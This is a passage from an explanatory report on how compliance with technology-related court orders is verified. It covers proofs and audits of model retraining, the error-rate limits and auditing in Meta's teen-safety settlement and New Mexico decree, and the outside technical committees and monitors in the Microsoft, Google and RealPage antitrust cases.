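| Fully replayable training (Donaghy and colleagues) | The rerun steps follow from the published data | 1.61 billion parameters, entire pretraining run | Training about 5 times slower |
| Replay of fine-tuning (Xia and colleagues) | The rerun steps match the sealed log | 14 billion parameters, 300 steps | Training 13–50% slower at 7 billion parameters |
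| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning (*VeriLoRA*) | The steps were correct, with the weights kept secret | Under 13 billion parameters | Up to 10 minutes per example |
| Zero-knowledge test of a finished model (Liang and colleagues) | The committed model has the stated loss on the auditor's texts | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations |

Another option is to use a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that can certify which program it ran. But according to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), most widely available ones are in ordinary processors, where training a large model is often impractical.

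Forbidden data can go undetected even when the training log is valid. Rerunning the logged steps confirms that the listed data produced the weights, but someone also has to search that data for the forbidden files. The search would not flag text written by an older model that had trained on those files. The log also has to start from the random initial weights, because a log of fine-tuning alone would not show whether the original model was trained on forbidden data.

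### What a court could ask for today

No existing test can prove that a finished model has kept no trace of some data, so a court shouldn't order a company to provide that proof. It can get good evidence about how a company builds a replacement, provided the order comes before the training, because nobody can rerun steps that the company didn't record. A judge could reasonably require the company to:

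1. Give a copy of the forbidden data to a custodian before deleting its own. Otherwise nobody can search a training set for the data or test a model for it.
2. Train the replacement from random weights, or from a checkpoint that demonstrably predates the data, and log the run.
3. Let an inspector search the whole training set for exact and near copies, and trace the source of any machine-written text.
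4. Seal the log and then rerun steps that the inspector picks at random.

If the company won't open its training set to an inspector, the search could in principle use cryptography. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a developer commits cryptographically to its data and weights, proves that the weights were trained on that data, and later answers auditors' questions with further proofs. Proving training takes so much computation that this is only realistic for small models.

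Nobody has demonstrated any of these methods on a model as large as the leading laboratories' largest. A fivefold slowdown would be very hard to justify at that scale. Rerunning a few hundred steps on the company's own hardware, with a tight tolerance, would take far less computation and should catch the known substitutions, though the inspector would then depend on the company's machines. Developers can also prepare for deletion by using a method that Thudi and colleagues describe, which splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. Removing a document then requires retraining only one of the models.

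A judge who prefers a narrower order might let the company keep its model and use unlearning. The company should then have to supply a close comparison model and pass two tests against it. The first is a membership test on the whole collection, with matched documents. The second is a fine-tuning test of whether the company's model recovers the forgotten material faster than the comparison model learns it. A clear failure would be strong evidence against the company, but a pass would mean only that today's tests had found nothing. The order could therefore require the company to keep a sealed copy of the weights so that a later inspector can try better tests on the same model.

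## How are orders to redesign a product checked?

A test account can show whether a company has redesigned an app, but not whether the new design reaches teenagers who signed up as adults.

Two orders from August 2026 require Meta to change Instagram and Facebook for teenagers, and compliance with them is checked in very different ways. A judge in Santa Fe, New Mexico, imposed the first on August 6, after two trials. Meta agreed to the second on August 26, less than ten days into a federal trial in Oakland, California. It settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia for up to about $17 billion and admitted no wrongdoing, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

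Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the Oakland judgment on the day the parties filed it, PPC Land reported. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) describes the settlement agreement as "incorporated into, and made a part of," the judgment, so the court can punish violations of the agreement's detailed terms as contempt. Only the participating governments and the courts can use that power, though. The settlement gives private parties no new right to enforce it, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

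### Turning duties into numbers

Under the settlement, teenagers generally get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. The judgment took effect on August 27, which gives Meta until late February 2027 to make the product changes. The time limits come in two phases that depend on Meta's competitors, according to *A view from DC* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

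A fifteen-year-old whom Meta takes for an adult gets none of these protections. Section II of the settlement agreement therefore limits how often age assurance, meaning any method of establishing or estimating a user's age, may make that mistake. The measure is a false positive rate:

False positive rate = minors the method classes as adults ÷ all minors the method assesses

The limits differ by age group, and by whether Meta buys the method from a vendor or builds its own:

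| Method | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Bought | 3% | 10% |
| Meta's own, at first | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own, later | 5% | 10% |

Meta has two years to reach the later limits, according to EFF (2026), the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. (EFF's summary gives 3% for the younger group under both kinds of method. The agreement's figure for Meta's own methods is 5%.)

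Suppose that Meta's own method classes 1,200 of 20,000 users aged 13 to 15 as adults (6%), and 1,300 of 10,000 users aged 16 and 17 (13%). Meta would meet both the first limits but neither of the later ones, which would require it to reduce the errors to 1,000 in each group. A method that Meta bought would be allowed at most 600 errors in the younger group.

Setting separate limits for the two groups is sensible. Seventeen-year-olds are hard to tell from eighteen-year-olds, so a single limit for all minors would have to be loose enough to allow many mistakes about thirteen-year-olds. A limit on overall accuracy would be worse. According to IAPP, a Utah law that a court has blocked for now would require 95% overall accuracy. In March 2024, Instagram had 195,453 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico and 1,030,640 adult users. A method that made no mistakes about the adults could class 31%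 of the teenagers as adults and still be right about 95% of all users.

The limits don't cover the opposite error, classifying adults as minors. A method that classified every user as a minor would have a false positive rate of zero, but adults would have to prove their age to get their accounts back. Meta has strong commercial reasons to avoid that, so the omission probably matters more for adults' privacy than for compliance.

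### What the error rates leave out

An auditor can measure these rates more precisely with a larger sample. If a test on 1,000 users aged 13 to 15 finds 45 errors, the measured rate is 4.5%, just inside Meta's later limit, but because of chance the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.2% to 5.8%. With 10,000 users and the same measured rate, the range narrows to 4.1% to 4.9%, and the auditor could say with some confidence that Meta had passed.

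The tester also has to know the test users' real ages. Teenagers who agree to show a researcher their passport may be easier to classify than teenagers who lied about their birth date when they signed up. Guidehouse had a similar problem with Meta's race estimates, because it could compare them with another calculation but not with users' actual race.

A larger gap comes from what counts as an error. IAPP points out that the settlement excludes "method circumvention" from the false positives, so a fourteen-year-old who passes the check by using an older brother's face isn't counted as an error. New York's stricter rules on age assurance count inconclusive results as false positives and separately require platforms to detect circumvention with 98% accuracy.

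Nobody outside Meta knows the real figures, but an invented example shows how much this could matter. If 10,000 users aged 13 to 15 go through a bought method, it might mistake 250 for adults, give inconclusive results for 300, and let 800 through because they tricked it. Counting only the plain mistakes gives a rate of 2.5%, and Meta passes. Adding the inconclusive results, as New York does, makes it 5.5%. But 1,050 of these teenagers, or 10.5%, would have adult accounts, including those who tricked the method. Excluding that group is partly reasonable, since a company can't fully control what its users do, but it leaves out the failures that a determined teenager is most likely to cause.

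The agreement also presumes that Meta complies when it uses a method bought from a vendor. A legal presumption normally holds until somebody produces evidence against it, so the side that doubts the vendor's method would have to show that it fails. This presumption doesn't cover Meta's own methods. EFF imagines Meta treating people as adults if their Facebook accounts are over 18 years old, or if Meta has identified them as the spouses of verified adults. Meta could rely on such rules only if they meet the accuracy standards, which EFF reads as requiring a formal assessment.

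Meta can therefore choose between a strict limit with a lighter burden of proof and a looser limit with a heavier one. The presumption saves the auditor from retesting products that many companies use. But a vendor's method may perform worse on Instagram's users than on the vendor's test subjects, because Instagram's users have more reason to fool it. If nobody tests the method on Instagram's users, a 3% limit could protect teenagers less than a 5% limit that has been tested on them.

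### How the audit works

Section III of the agreement sets up the audit, which runs in this order:

1. Selection. The parties had sixty days from the effective date to select an auditor, which put the deadline at October 26, 2026. Neither Meta nor the states appear to have announced a name by early December.
2. Work plan. The auditor works from a plan that fixes what it will examine.
3. Access. The auditor can get at raw data, systems and staff. JURIST describes the access as covering relevant company material that isn't legally privileged.
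4. Draft and final reports. The auditor reports to a bipartisan committee of state attorneys general.
5. Correction. Meta must produce a corrective plan within 30 days of a final report, and the plan needs approval within 90.
6. Publication. The public gets a summary of the findings.

This is far more access than Guidehouse had under the housing decree, where it worked mainly from a table Meta had compiled. With raw data, an auditor can see which users Meta left out of an age assurance test and whether anyone relabeled an error as circumvention.

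The agreement also protects employees who talk to the auditor. This could be its most useful clause, because an auditor who can request any document still has to know which documents exist. The New Mexico case shows how much insiders can add. Arturo Bejar, a former senior engineering director at Meta, testified there that Instagram is very good at connecting people with their interests, including people whose interest is little girls. An internal test from June 2019 found that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. An auditor who didn't know about that test would have had little reason to request it.

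The states in the Oakland case also relied heavily on Meta's internal research, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). They obtained it through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial. A settlement ends discovery, and employees who can speak safely may be the best replacement for it during the auditor's term.

Despite the protection, an engineer may still worry about losing a promotion or gaining a reputation for disloyalty, and neither is easy to prove in a retaliation complaint. The limit to unprivileged material also excludes confidential legal advice. A company that routes its internal safety reviews through its lawyers can try to withhold those reviews from an auditor, although privilege covers only the advice, not the underlying facts.

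### Where the audit is weak

Meta pays the auditor, as it paid Guidehouse, and an auditor may go easy on a client whose fees it wants to keep. Reporting to the attorneys general reduces that risk, because the auditor must also satisfy the states. The California Attorney General emphasizes the auditor's "expansive access to information" and its right to bring concerns to the attorneys general. That right is valuable if it lets the auditor report a problem without waiting for the next report.

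Confidentiality is probably the more serious weakness. Guidehouse published its calculations on the housing ads, but most of the new audit will stay confidential. A public summary could report that Meta met its limits without revealing that it passed by a tenth of a point. A useful summary would include the measured rates, the sample sizes, the number of cases that Meta classed as circumvention, and how the tester established people's true ages. Publishing these details would not identify teenagers or help them get around the check.

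Privacy rules may also make the audit harder. The settlement limits how Meta can use age-assurance data, and ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture* also describes a deletion rule. Both protect users, whose selfies and identity documents could leak. But if Meta has deleted the selfie behind a decision, an auditor can't check whether the decision was right. The auditor would probably test the method on volunteers whose ages are known instead, which again raises the question of whether volunteers resemble the teenagers who lie about their age.

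Some of the auditor's recommendations are non-binding. For example, an auditor might find that people can easily get around a method with borrowed identity cards. Circumvention doesn't count toward the error rate, so Meta could still be within its limits and might be free to ignore the advice.

Most of Meta's duties last ten years, but the auditor serves for about five. If Meta takes the full two years to reach its later error limits, the auditor will monitor its compliance with them for about three years. After the auditor leaves, nobody will have the same access for the remaining five years. The states could still go to court, but they would need another source of evidence. Tricks for fooling age checks will also change, so an error rate that the auditor verified in 2031 would be weak evidence of the rate in 2035.

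### What New Mexico's court ordered

New Mexico took Meta to judgment instead of settling. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer-protection law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. After a second trial, without a jury, Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms the community at large. His ruling, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), orders Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund for prevention and treatment, and to change its products for five years.

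The two orders overlap in subject but differ in almost every detail that affects checking:

| | Multistate settlement | New Mexico decree |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for teenagers | Generally two hours a day | 90 hours a month |
| Night | No access, midnight to 6 a.m. | No push notifications, 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Like counts | Hidden by default | Hidden by default; a parent must agree to a change |
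| Limit on age errors | 3% to 14%, by age and method | None |
| Outside reviewer | Auditor for about five years | None for now |
| Regular reports | Auditor's reports, mostly confidential | Meta's own reports, filed in court twice a year |
| Length | Ten years for most duties | Five years |

A limit of 90 hours a month averages three hours a day, but a teenager could also use it up by spending nine hours a day on Instagram for ten days. The limit will mainly affect the heaviest users. According to testimony at the trial, the top 1% of New Mexico teenagers on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day there, or about 145 hours a month. A researcher with a test account would need almost four days of continuous use to check the monthly limit, but could check a two-hour limit in an afternoon.

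The decree also bans push notifications during school hours, except for messages from a user's connections and urgent alerts. Meta may not weaken the required protections before the five years are up unless the state or the court agrees.

The order's rules on AI chatbots are absolute. Meta must "prohibit and prevent" New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots, and must stop adults from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor. The judge had little patience with Meta on this point, because the company expressed surprise that people misused its chatbots after spending much of both trials explaining how often teenagers get around its safety tools.

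Read literally, "prevent" makes a single bad conversation a violation. The standard is clear, but the decree doesn't provide a test for it. If a chatbot failed once in every 10,000 conversations, a tester who tried 1,000 would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, yet the chatbot would fail about 100 times in a million conversations. The settlement's error rates, by contrast, allow a known share of failures, and a sample can show whether Meta stayed within that limit.

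The judge called certainty about which users are over 13 and which are over 18 the key to making the platforms safe, but ordered little more on age than Meta had offered. The main obstacle was COPPA, the federal law on children's online privacy, which restricts the collection of data from children under 13. The judge concluded that the court couldn't order Meta to collect such data even to check ages, and that the law also makes it harder for Meta to train a model to recognize young children. Meta must still use "reasonable best efforts" to build one within two years. The judge described the whole package as "far from ideal or sufficient".

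Some of these duties apply only when Meta's own software flags a user. Meta must ask for proof of age from users whom its systems predict to be under 13, and mark their accounts for deletion if they don't provide it within 30 days. If the systems recognized few children, Meta would have little to do and would still be in compliance. A stricter rule applies when Meta believes that a user is under 18 but can't estimate a precise age. Meta must then treat the user as a minor until the user proves otherwise.

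The multistate settlement deals with part of the COPPA problem by agreement. ComplexDiscovery reports that the attorneys general released their child-privacy claims over the data Meta needs for its under-13 model. A court imposing terms after a trial can't waive other people's claims this way. The release also doesn't bind the FTC, which wasn't a party to the settlement.

### Why the court left the algorithm alone

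New Mexico also asked for changes to the algorithms that recommend posts and accounts. The judge had found that Meta designed features to maximize engagement and that these features harmed teenagers. He or she had also named recommended connections between adults and minors as the most significant source of exploitation. But the decree does not order any changes to the algorithms' design.

The judge gave three reasons. The state's requests were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". They would interfere unreasonably with Meta's business. They would also change how Meta displays other people's posts, which would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability as publishers of what their users post.

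The judge used an analogy that Meta had proposed, comparing its platforms to a factory that pollutes. A court can make the owner stop the pollution, but it can't demolish the factory or take over production. In the judge's view, changing the algorithm would be like putting the factory into receivership, where a court-appointed manager runs it.

Arvind Narayanan, the state's expert on social media algorithms, testified that Meta could optimize for other things, such as education, well-being or what users say they value in the long run. These options are technically feasible, but it is hard to see how a court would decide whether Meta had done enough. The objection about vagueness is convincing but limited.

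A court order can set measurable requirements for an algorithm. Meta's 2022 housing decree left the design to Meta and set limits on the result. Meta's 2019 test suggests a comparable figure for this case, the share of accounts recommended to suspicious adults that belong to teenagers. Another chapter of the New Mexico decree in effect sets a limit of zero on the recommendation algorithm's output, by forbidding Meta from ever recommending a minor's account to an adult who isn't already connected to it.

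A tester could check the rule by setting up adult accounts and recording whom Instagram recommends to them. The weak point is again age, because if Instagram recommends a fourteen-year-old who is registered as twenty, Meta's software and compliance figures both count that user as an adult.

The judge also declined to restrict autoplay and endless scrolling, partly on free speech grounds and partly because only Meta was before the court. Competitors use the same features, so rules for Meta alone could drive its users to them. The multistate settlement goes a little further on feeds, requiring Meta to offer teenagers one that isn't personalized. Because Meta agreed to this, no one had to decide whether a court may order it.

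### Checking without a monitor

New Mexico asked for a child safety monitor, but the judge refused. The judge reasoned that a pollution monitor measures known pollutants against set levels, whereas this monitor would have chosen what to measure, decided what level was acceptable and perhaps told the company to make a different product. The judge added that one monitor was unlikely to be useful across so many different duties.

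The first objection is good, but the multistate settlement shows how to meet it by setting the limits first and then appointing someone to measure compliance with them. The second is weaker because the court could have had a monitor check only the duties with numerical requirements.

The judge instead tried to write requirements clear enough for the state to enforce on its own. New Mexico's justice department may delegate the review to any agency or outside expert it chooses, and the court may appoint a monitor or special master for a requirement that keeps causing disputes. But the decree doesn't give those reviewers a standing right of access to Meta's systems. The state has to suspect a violation before it can ask the court for help, so this arrangement is poorly suited to finding violations that nobody suspects, which is the main use of a monitor.

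The state depends on Meta for regular information. The company must report on its compliance by June 30 and December 31 each year and file the reports in the court record, so the first is due by December 31, 2026. The public will be able to read these reports, whereas the settlement does not guarantee public access to its audit reports.

Meta will still be reporting on itself, and the same judge had just found its self-reporting inadequate. Meta publishes figures on how much content breaks its rules. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, testified that these figures measure Meta's compliance with its own ability to detect problems, and the New Mexico First Judicial District Court found that they do not adequately inform the public about the risks to young users.

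One numerical duty in the decree has this flaw. Within 30 days, Meta had to report its rate of detecting new child sexual abuse material, and it must improve that rate by at least 5% by the end of the five years. The decree doesn't define the rate. If it means the share of all such material that Meta catches, Meta itself would have to estimate how much it misses. The 5% is ambiguous too, since from a starting rate of 60% it could mean reaching 63% or 65%. A company can also make its target easier by reporting a low starting rate.

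Another duty is much easier to check, because the police it is meant to help will see the result. Meta sends reports of suspected child exploitation to a national clearinghouse, which passes them to the police. A New Mexico commander testified that officers needed a warrant to open about 75% of Meta's reports, because no human at Meta had looked at the contents. Meta must now have a person review every report of new abuse material involving users in the state. If it complies, the police should need fewer warrants, which they can count themselves.

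The decree also helps outside researchers by requiring Meta to keep running the Meta Content Library, its data service for research. University oversight boards, rather than Meta, will decide who qualifies to use it.

An appeal could delay all this. If Meta posts a supersedeas bond, which guarantees payment if the appeal fails, the five-year period pauses during the appeal, so Meta can't use it up by litigating. Whether Meta has appealed or posted the bond is unconfirmed.

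### Critics and defenders

Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, called the multistate settlement weaker than the result in New Mexico, according to Fortune (2026). He has a point about the money, since New Mexico won $942 million for about 2.1 million residents, or some $440 each, while the settlement's $17 billion, spread across most of the rest of the country, is less than $60 each. But the settlement is clearly stronger on checking compliance, because it has error limits, an auditor with access to raw data, and protection for employees, all of which the New Mexico result lacks.

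EFF called the settlement a bad deal for teenagers and for all social media users. Other users are affected because Meta can't identify the teenagers without assessing everyone's age. EPIC credited the attorneys general but said more was needed to address "abusive underlying data practices".

James Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, one of the deal's defenders, told Bansal and Hendrix that it proved "the prospect of paying real money works". Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, makes the more modest point that settlements are compromises and rarely satisfy advocacy groups. The New Mexico decree supports that view, because the state won both of its trials but still failed to get a monitor or any change to the algorithm's design.

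Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, urged TikTok and YouTube to make the same commitments. Meta has an obvious interest in binding its rivals, but the New Mexico judge also worried that teenagers would move to other apps, and wrote that legislatures should set rules for the whole industry. The attorneys general seem to agree. In November 2026 nearly all of them asked Congress for further protections for minors online, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

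## How do antitrust orders let outside experts inspect software?

The New Mexico judge declined to appoint a monitor at Meta, but a federal court in Washington has twice placed outside engineers in a dominant technology company with the right to read its source code, the instructions its programmers write. A third antitrust case, over software that recommends rents, would restrict the data that can be used to train a pricing model.

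### Eight years inside Microsoft

The federal government and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998 for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly. In its *Final Judgment* (2002), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia required Microsoft, among other things, to license its communications protocols. These are the rules a Windows computer follows when it exchanges data with a Microsoft server, and rivals need them to make servers that work with Windows as well as Microsoft's do.

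The judgment created a technical committee of three software experts. The plaintiffs chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. According to *U.S. Antitrust Case*, Microsoft's archive of court papers, Harry Saal and Franklin Fite were nominated in November 2002 and Edward Stritter in January 2003.

Microsoft paid the committee's costs and gave it an office on its campus. Members could read the source code after signing a confidentiality agreement. They worked on site, read code, interviewed employees and tested products, according to *Designing the Technical Committee* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The study's contributors include an employee of Google's rival DuckDuckGo. However, the plaintiffs could not use the committee's findings as evidence in an enforcement hearing, and its members could not testify, so the government had to prove any violation the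 committee found from other evidence.

The committee spent the longest on the protocols. Microsoft had to describe them in documents complete enough for a competitor's engineers to work from, and the committee checked the documents by trying to build working software from them. Reading Microsoft's code would have shown the committee how a protocol worked, but not whether an outsider could follow the documents.

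The documents were not good enough, and in 2006 Microsoft began rewriting them. The Justice Department asked the court to have Bob Muglia, a senior Microsoft executive, available at hearings to report on the project. Most of the judgment was due to expire in November 2007. In September 2006 the judge extended the protocol provisions by two years because competitors still lacked the documents they were due under those provisions. She later extended most of the rest to the same date. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Second Modified Final Judgment* (2009) then moved the end to May 2011, extending what was originally a five-year decree to eight and a half years.

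By then Netscape, the browser at the center of the original case, had almost disappeared. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft's Decade of Antitrust Scrutiny Ends* (2011) put Netscape's share of the browser market at over 90% in the mid-1990s and under 1% by the end of 2006. The committee's job was to check Microsoft's conduct, not whether competition had recovered.

### The committee for Google search

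In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in web search and in the text ads that appear beside the results. The court's *Final Judgment*, dated December 5, 2025, restricts the contracts Google uses to distribute its products and requires it to share some search data and results with qualified competitors. Most of its terms took effect on February 3, 2026, and last six years.

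The technical committee has five members, with expertise in fields such as software engineering, artificial intelligence, economics and data privacy. The federal government, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google each choose one member. Those three members choose the other two by majority vote, so the two government picks can outvote Google's. Neither side can reject the other's choice unless that person fails the eligibility rules.

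Those rules bar anyone who worked for Google or a competitor in the six months before appointment, and anyone a party hired as an expert in the case. Members also can't work for Google or a competitor during their service or for a year afterwards, unless the judge allows it. The limits for Microsoft's committee were stricter, at one year before appointment and two years after service.

The committee can interview any Google employee, copy any document, and enter any building or use any system that employees can, within reason. It may "study, interrogate, and interact with" Google's source code and algorithms under a separate confidentiality agreement. Google pays all the committee's costs, including staff, and late payment is a violation. If Google thinks a bill is too high, it must put the disputed money in escrow and prove that the charge is unreasonable.

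Committee members may share what they learn only with one another, their staff, Google, the plaintiffs and the court, and they can't make public statements about their work. They report to the plaintiffs every three months for the first three years and every six months after that, and must notify them immediately of a suspected violation. Unlike in the Microsoft case, the plaintiffs can use the committee's reports as evidence when they enforce the judgment, although no member has to testify.

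The plaintiffs also have four years after the judgment expires to bring a case over an earlier violation, and can ask for at least four more years of compliance. Google can therefore still face consequences for a violation after the committee leaves.

Google (2025) objected that the plaintiffs' draft would give the plaintiffs and the committee the power to define what Google had to do. New Mexico's judge had a similar worry about a monitor who would choose what to measure. Under the final text, the committee does help design the remedy, for example by advising on privacy safeguards for the shared data and on which competitors qualify, but Google can contest in court any recommendation about what the judgment means or requires.

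### The first year

The judge appointed the committee's first three members on January 21, 2026, as MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026) reported. According to PYMNTS, the Justice Department had chosen Tammy Savage, who chairs the committee; the Colorado group had chosen Gerry Campbell; and Google had chosen John Abowd. Google argued that the jobs should be part-time, with pay closer to that of the expert witnesses in the case.

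The members started full work only on March 30, after two months of negotiation over their contracts. The Justice Department's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), filed on May 4, describes the next five weeks:

- The members set up a legal entity, hired a controller and a head of human resources, and sent Google their first invoices, which it paid within three weeks.
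- On April 2, the plaintiffs passed on a request to interview a Google employee about data security. A month later Google had not named the person.
- On April 27, the committee made its first formal demand for documents, about Google's existing agreements to supply other companies with search results and ads. Google began producing them four days later.
- Google sent its first draft of the source-code agreement on April 14, more than four months after the judgment. It was still unsigned on May 4, and whether the parties have signed it since is unconfirmed.

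The committee spent its first months on offices, contracts and license terms rather than code. The judge had expected the setup to take a year and allowed for it in the six-year term. But the committee has to help design much of the remedy before it can inspect how well Google carries it out, and the Microsoft case suggests that such schedules run late.

The parties also fought over what Google could see. Competitors' complaints can give the committee useful leads, but competitors may hold back if Google will read what they send. Google wanted access to everything from outsiders that the committee "considered" in making a recommendation. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of May 29 gave it only the material that the committee relied on for the main points, with a right to ask for more. At a June hearing, the judge said that Google deserved more information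 about the committee itself, according to May (2026), in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*.

The ban on working for competitors also makes recruitment harder, because it covers the committee's staff and the judgment counts any provider of a general-purpose AI chatbot in the United States as a competitor. The Justice Department and Google's *Joint Status Report* (2026) of August 14 proposes a list of eleven companies that the ban would cover, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. An engineer who understands large ranking models would be unable to work for many of the best-paying employers in the field for a year. The rule protects the committee's independence, but it also makes the dispute over pay more important than it looks.

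Both sides have appealed. Google wants the monopoly finding overturned (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026), and if it succeeds, the committee would lose its legal basis. The enforcers want the appeals court to stop Google from sharing its search-ad revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026).

Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for oral argument as early as December 9, 2026, but whether the court agreed to that date is unconfirmed. Google asked to suspend part of the judgment during the appeal but did not ask for the committee's work to stop, according to Tech Policy Press' *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*. In the trial court, Google said in October that the enforcers' latest proposals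 go beyond the remedies order (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

### RealPage and the age of rental data

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department alleged that competing landlords used it to share private data and align their prices. The two sides proposed a settlement on November 24, 2025. A judge must find that a federal antitrust settlement serves the public interest before entering it. It is unconfirmed whether the judge has entered this one.

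The Justice Department (2025) separates two uses of data. Runtime operation means producing a recommended rent for a particular apartment. RealPage could not use competitors' nonpublic data for this purpose, with limited exceptions, and Hogan Lovells' *Proposed DOJ settlement provides guidance on use of competitive information* notes that the restriction applies to old data as well as new. Model training means analyzing data to build the model. RealPage could train on competitors' nonpublic data if it was at least 12 months old and did not come from a lease still in effect.

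According to the Justice Department's announcement, RealPage would not be allowed to use models that estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. It would also have to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts, stop surveying landlords for sensitive data, and accept a court-appointed monitor. The department's usual terms for antitrust monitors give them access to a company's staff, records and facilities, at the company's expense.

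The age limit is a good example of a rule that an inspector can check. Suppose RealPage trained a model on February 1, 2027, and the age of a record runs from the day the lease was signed. Four invented leases would come out as follows:

| Lease | Signed | Ends | Allowed in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | November 1, 2025 | October 31, 2026 | Yes |
| B | December 1, 2025 | March 31, 2027 | No, still in effect |
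| C | April 1, 2026 | September 30, 2026 | No, only ten months old |
| D | June 1, 2026 | May 31, 2027 | No, on both grounds |

A monitor could test the whole model in four steps:

1. List every model that is producing recommendations, and confirm by hash that the files on the live servers are the ones RealPage handed over.
2. Get the training data for each model and the date of the training run, and apply both rules to every record by computer.
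3. Draw a random sample of records and compare their dates with the landlords' own lease files. This catches wrong dates in RealPage's database. If one record in 200 were really too recent, a sample of 600 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.
4. Trace the inputs that have no lease date. An average rent for a neighborhood may include last month's leases, and only the code that computed it will show which ones. The monitor should also check whether the model started from the weights of an older one trained on active leases.

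The second step relies on RealPage's account of its training data, so a monitor who doubted that account would want to rerun part of the training from a sealed log.

The runtime rule needs a different test. The monitor could run a copy of the software to price an apartment, raise the private rents stored for a competing building by 20%, and run it again with everything else unchanged. If the recommended rent changes, the software is using data the rule prohibits. If it doesn't, the software may still use that data under other conditions, such as when a building is nearly full. The monitor would learn which conditions to try by reading the code.

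Passing all these tests would show that RealPage had followed the data rules, but landlords could still be charging similar rents, because a model can learn a lot about how competitors set prices from year-old data.

### Who chooses, who sees and who pays

| | Microsoft (2002) | Google search (2025) | RealPage (proposed 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | One member each for the plaintiffs and Microsoft, who pick a third | Two members for the plaintiffs and one for Google, who pick two more by majority | The court appoints a monitor |
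| What they may open | Source code, documents, staff interviews, systems that employees can use | The same, with algorithms named as well as source code | Staff, records and facilities, on the department's usual terms |
| Whom they may tell | Microsoft, the plaintiffs and the court | Google, the plaintiffs and the court | The department and the court, on the usual terms |
| Use of findings in court | Barred | Allowed when enforcing the judgment | Not barred by the usual terms |
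| Who pays | Microsoft | Google | RealPage, on the usual terms |

In all three cases the company pays the outside experts, as Meta does for Guidehouse and for the auditor of its teen-safety settlement. That auditor also has access to raw data, systems and staff. The Google judgment limits the influence that comes with paying. Google can't end the committee's work by withholding money, and the plaintiffs, not Google, approve its staff and budget. The model is also spreading. In September 2026, a court ordered another monitor in a separate case over Google's advertising technology (Hale (2026), in *Google's ad tech monopoly will remain, but must relax rules*).

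Their shared weakness is secrecy. Guidehouse published its calculations about Meta's housing ads, but the public will learn what Google's committee finds only if the plaintiffs or the judge put it in a public filing.

### What code access adds and what it misses

Output data covers only the cases that have happened. Code can reveal a rule that applies once in a million searches, or one that an engineer has written but not yet switched on. It also shows where data comes from. Google, for example, must share the user data behind two of its ranking systems, GLUE and RankEmbed. A competitor that receives a file from Google cannot tell whether a column is missing, but an engineer who can read the code that feeds those systems can list the data they use and compare that list with the file.

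But the same code can behave differently depending on its configuration, the settings that switch features on or off for particular users or countries. A committee that reads a copy of the code in a secure room won't know which settings are in use. Google often runs experiments on a fraction of its traffic. The judgment requires it to report lasting changes to its ad auction, including those that result from experiments, but not the experiments themselves. The committee can use the same systems as employees, so it could look for the experiments itself, but it would have to keep looking because the settings may change every day.

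Models trained on data are harder to inspect through their code. The code for training a ranking model may be short and stay the same for years while the company retrains the model every night. The model's behavior depends on its weights, which nobody can read as instructions. An inspector therefore needs the training data, the ability to run the model, and a record of which version was live each day.

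Employees can also influence rents without changing the code, by overriding a recommended rent in a spreadsheet or telling landlords on a call what their competitors are planning. RealPage's settlement would ban discussion of pricing strategies, or of trends drawn from nonpublic data, at the company's meetings about the software. To check compliance with that ban, a monitor would have to interview people who attended.

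## Where has verification failed, and why?

Google's technical committee is too new to have a record, but the FTC's privacy orders are old enough to judge. The best documented is the one against Facebook, which from 2012 required an outside firm to report regularly on how the company protected users' data. The firm kept reporting that the controls worked, even while the data misuse behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal was happening.

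### Facebook's first order

The FTC alleged that Facebook let users restrict who saw their information but passed it to outside app developers anyway. Facebook settled in November 2011, and the order became final in July 2012. According to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, the 2012 order barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and from sharing data well beyond a user's settings without express consent. Facebook also had to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and have an independent professional assess it, once at the start and then every two years.

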